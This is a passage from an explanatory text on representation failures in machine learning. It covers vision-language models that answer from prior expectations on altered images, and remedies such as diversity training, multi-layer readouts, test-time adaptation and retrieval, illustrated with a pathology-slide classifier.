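Vision-language models have a different weakness. They answer from memory when a picture contradicts what is usual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on pictures of familiar subjects with one detail changed, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. In May 2025, all five answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On a test made up mostly of altered images, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and about three-quarters of their answers were what would normally be correct.

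Newer models have improved, but by very different amounts. Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives scores on the same benchmark. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) and *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on other sets of altered images.

| Source and date | Model | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, May 2025 | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% |
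| Bytedance Seed, March 2026 | GPT-5.1 | not given | 21.7% |
| Bytedance Seed, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 30.2% |
| Bytedance Seed, March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 50.6% |
| Bytedance Seed, March 2026 | Seed1.8 | not given | 62.0% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, July 2026 | GPT-5, counting only | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, revised October 2026 | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |

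Scores from different sources are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.0% in the original study and 24.3% in Bytedance's table. The subject of the images also matters, since GPT-5 did better on altered industrial images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). People answered 97.5% of the altered questions in *CounterCount* correctly, so the pictures were clear enough for people to read.

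At least some of the missing details reach the model's vectors. Vo and colleagues fitted linear probes to the models' image encoders, and the probes were 95.26% accurate at counting legs. An image generator had added all the extra legs, so the probes may have partly detected traces of the editing. Alzahrani and colleagues increased 14 open models' attention to the parts that needed counting. This added no information, yet it raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points.

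Experiments that add worked examples to the prompt provide better evidence. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 pictures, some ordinary and some altered, with correct answers before asking about a new one. In results published in October 2026, 16 examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The weights stayed the same, so the model must already have been able to extract much of the relevant detail.

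Vo and colleagues had found that such examples did not help, but they tested different models, and their examples did not balance ordinary and altered pictures the way Wang and colleagues' did. Model size also matters, since the versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion weights gained much less than the largest one. In the counting task, examples raised the largest model's score by 29.4 points on altered animals but lowered it by 6.3 on normal ones.

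Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured when the picture wins over memory. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each of 11 open models they fitted the formula

log-odds that the picture wins = a log τ − bπ + c,

where τ is the clarity of the picture and π is how strongly the model favours the usual answer when it sees no picture. Both a and b were positive in nearly every model. A clearer picture therefore helps whether the usual answer is strongly or weakly expected, but the formula explained only 3 to 10% of the differences in outcome.

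Clarity also mattered for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which the researchers tested for the same study in November 2026. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the surprising object, these models' answers matched the picture 83 to 91% of the time, compared with 30 to 51% for random crops of the same size.

In the open models, the evidence about the object passes through a small set of *attention heads*, components that move information from one position to another. When Vankadaru and DuTell disabled these heads, the models answered from memory more often. Amplifying the heads was much less effective, restoring the answer based on the picture in only 12 to 33% of the cases where memory had overridden it.

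Broad training adds features, but it may also make this problem worse because the model also learns what is usual. In two model families that Vo and colleagues examined, larger versions tended to do worse on altered images. A large model that analyses tissue slides might detect the rare cell and still output the common finding.

### Genomic models and small supervised networks

The genetic comparison mentioned earlier comes from *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which covered 18 tasks, such as finding the stretches of DNA that switch genes on. Yang and colleagues reproduce these average scores:

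| Model | Weights | DNA letters seen in pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer, human genomes | 2.5 billion | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 2.5 billion | 174 billion | 0.697 |
| Caduceus-PH, the best pretrained model | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| Wide ResNet, trained for each task | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 |
| Network designed and tuned for each task | 10.5 million | none | 0.761 |

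The first two rows support the case for varied data. Pretraining on many species gave a better score than pretraining on human genomes, even though it used less than a hundredth as many DNA letters. Any two people's genomes are almost identical, so adding more human genomes mostly repeats what is already in the training data.

The results are weaker evidence that pretraining loses features, because the winning method searched for a suitable network design and tuned the training separately for each task. An ordinary Wide ResNet without pretraining scored 0.694, about the same as the large model trained on many species, so much of the winner's lead probably comes from its design and tuning. To isolate the effect of missing features, researchers would have to train the same network on plenty of data for each task, with and without pretraining.

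### Fractured representations

A network can also keep everything it needs in a form that is hard to reuse. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each produce a single image. Some had evolved through an open-ended search, while others had learned to produce the same images by ordinary gradient descent. Each hidden unit's activity across the image forms a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built its output.

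The outputs matched, but the networks' internal representations looked very different. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, changing one weight tended to distort several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*, because it splits one concept across unconnected parts of the network and mixes unrelated concepts together.

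If the slide classifier were fractured, it might detect the same cell shape in separate ways under a pink stain and a purple one. A readout fitted on pink slides would then fail on purple slides, even though the vector encoded the shape in both cases.

The paper says that large models may be damaged, but its experiment is far from conclusive. A network that produces only one image can do so without representing "mouth" as a separate thing, so the narrow task, rather than gradient descent, could have caused the disorder. The evolved networks also had an unusual history, in which people had repeatedly picked images they found interesting.

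*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) had taken a more optimistic view. It found that more capable models tend to be more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and predicted that representations would converge as models learn more tasks. This doesn't rule out fracture, since two networks can represent the same images as similar even if one of them computes those similarities in a disorderly way. A more direct test would be to change one concept inside a large model and measure how much else changes.

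### Learning from images without labels

*Self-supervised* training uses a task made from the inputs themselves. In *contrastive* training, the network sees two altered versions of each image and learns to give them similar vectors, while giving different images dissimilar ones. Distinguishing millions of images takes far more features than sorting them into ten classes. In reconstruction, the network fills in missing parts of the input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches in each photograph and trained a network to restore them.

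The best self-supervised networks transfer well. In Odonnat and colleagues' comparison, DINOv2 scored 12 points higher on average than the network of the same size trained on labels. But DINOv2 was also trained on more images, and Fang and colleagues found that contrastive training on ImageNet alone added little or no effective robustness. Self-supervision seems to help most when the data are varied, and it makes varied data easier to use because nobody has to label them.

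These methods usually need a lot of computing, and each leaves out different information. Contrastive learning trains the network to discard whatever differs between the two versions of an image. If the alterations include random colour changes, the network will tend to discard stain colour, which helps it classify slides in a new stain but makes the new stain harder to detect.

Reconstruction favours features that affect many pixels, as in the rate-distortion example. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) kept only the image directions that account for 90% of the variation in pixels, and a classifier trained on the result reached 45% accuracy. A classifier trained on the directions with the least variation, which accounted for only 20% of it, reached 55%. A rare cell that covers a few dozen pixels would add very little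 to the reconstruction error.

Reconstruction can also leave features in a form that a linear readout can't use. A linear probe on one of He and colleagues' networks reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but retraining only the network's last block along with the probe raised this to 81.0%.

### Training models to rely on different features

Networks trained separately sometimes keep different features by chance. *Diversity training* makes this deliberate. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many models together and penalised pairs that responded to the same parts of the input. For two models, the loss is roughly

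loss₁ + loss₂ + λ (g₁ · g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ describe how each model's score changes with each input feature.

Suppose cell shape and crowding both predict every label, and each model can give either one a weight of 3. If both models use shape, then g₁ = g₂ = (3, 0) and their dot product is 9. If one model switches to crowding, its g becomes (0, 3) and the dot product falls to 0. Both models still classify every slide correctly, so the penalty favours using both features across the two models.

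The researchers tested this on images made of four tiles, each of which predicted the label by itself. After ordinary training, models used only the handwritten digit and scored 50%, no better than guessing, when the label could be predicted only from one of the other tiles. The set trained with the penalty included models that scored well above chance on the other tiles. Shah and colleagues had found that combining separately trained networks did not help on similar data.

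The main drawback is having to train dozens of models and then choose between them. Choosing requires labelled examples from the new conditions or someone who knows which feature to trust. The penalty can also push models towards useless features. If crowding predicted the label correctly only 70% of the time, a model that relied on it would be less accurate on the familiar slides.

### Reading from several layers

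If the later layers weaken a feature, the readout can also use earlier layers. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) collected the outputs of all layers of a frozen network, selected the most useful for a new task and fitted a linear readout to them. On average, this matched fine-tuning the whole network while using less than a hundredth of the training compute and storage. On tasks far from the original training data, it did better than fine-tuning.

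Even a single well-chosen layer can help. Odonnat and colleagues found that probing nine language models 60% of the way through, instead of at the end, raised average accuracy on 24 text classification tasks by 2.4 points.

A readout with more inputs also needs more labelled examples. A readout from all 24 layers of a network, with 1,024 numbers per layer, has 24,576 inputs and could easily fit coincidences in a set of only 200 labelled slides. Choosing the layers has the same problem, because the best ones for the old stain may not be the best for a new one.

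### Adjusting to new inputs without labels

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts the network to the inputs it receives in use. The simplest version changes only the steps that rescale the vectors. In training, these steps subtract each number's average and divide by its spread. After the inputs shift, the stored averages may be wrong, so the system calculates new ones from a batch of unlabelled inputs.

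The earlier classifier computed z = max(0, s + c), where s is +1 for tumours and −1 for healthy tissue, and a stain with c = −2 made z equal 0 for every slide. If the network subtracts the batch average of s + c before taking the maximum, it can recover the distinction. In a batch with equal numbers of tumour and healthy slides, that average is −2. Subtracting it leaves s, so z is again 1 for tumours and 0 for healthy tissue. Adaptation can work here because it acts on the encoder, before the maximum removes the information.

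In *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues corrected the averages and spreads in this way for a ResNet-50. Its error on corrupted ImageNet images fell from 76.7% to 62.2% of an older network's error.

The method assumes that only the appearance of the inputs has changed. If 90% of the slides in a batch show tumours, the average of s + c is −1.2, and subtracting it leaves z = 0.2 for tumours. The classifier misses all of them because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.5. This happens whenever tumours make up at least 75% of the batch. The hospital would also have to wait for enough slides to calculate a reliable average. But if it records the averages, it could tell from a jump from 0 to −2 that something in the laboratory had changed.

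### Looking up rare facts

*Retrieval* gives a model access to a searchable store, so the model doesn't have to keep every rare fact in its weights. When a question arrives, the system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. A fact that appears once in the store can be as easy to use as one that appears a thousand times, if the search finds it.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested this with the 14,000 Wikidata questions that Gu and colleagues later used. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion weights and access to retrieved passages did better than a much larger version of GPT-3 without retrieval. On popular subjects, models could often answer from memory.

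Retrieval requires someone to maintain the store, and each question takes longer to answer. Poor search results can also mislead the model. For about 10% of the questions, adding a retrieved passage changed GPT-3's answer from right to wrong.

The search also depends on a representation. If the hospital looked up similar past slides by comparing the classifier's vectors, and those vectors didn't encode the rare cell, the search would have no basis for picking out slides that contain it. A separate encoder or written descriptions of the slides could supply the missing information.

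### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what went wrong and on how much the hospital knows about the coming change. Varied data, reconstruction and combined networks can preserve features before anyone knows which ones will matter. To use augmentation or extra copies of rare examples, the hospital must decide in advance what may change or become common. Refitting the readout lets it postpone that decision but requires labelled slides from the new conditions.

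| Remedy | Problem it can address | Knowledge of the shift it requires |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | Absent or faint features | None, but the data must happen to include the relevant variation |
| Augmentation | Absent or faint features; reliance on misleading ones | Which properties may change without affecting the label |
| Contrastive training | Absent or faint features | Which differences the network can safely ignore |
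| Reconstruction | Absent features | None |
| Combining separately trained networks | Features absent or faint in some of the networks | None |
| Training models to differ | Features absent because another feature was enough | None in training, but choosing a model requires labels or expert advice |
| Repeating or rephrasing rare examples | Rare features that are absent or faint | Which rare features will matter |
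| Refitting the last layer | Faint or unused features | Labelled examples in which the misleading feature doesn't predict the label |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Unused features | Which usual answers may be wrong |
| Reading several layers | Features that later layers lose or weaken | Labelled examples from the new task or conditions |
| Test-time adaptation | Features lost or distorted by a change in appearance | None in advance, but it needs a batch of new inputs with a familiar mix of classes |
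| Retrieval | Facts absent from the model's weights | None, if the store contains the fact |
| Teacher-guided training | Unnoticed change | None, but it needs a teacher with a broader representation |
| Two-stage filter | Unnoticed change of domain | None, but it needs a second, broader encoder |
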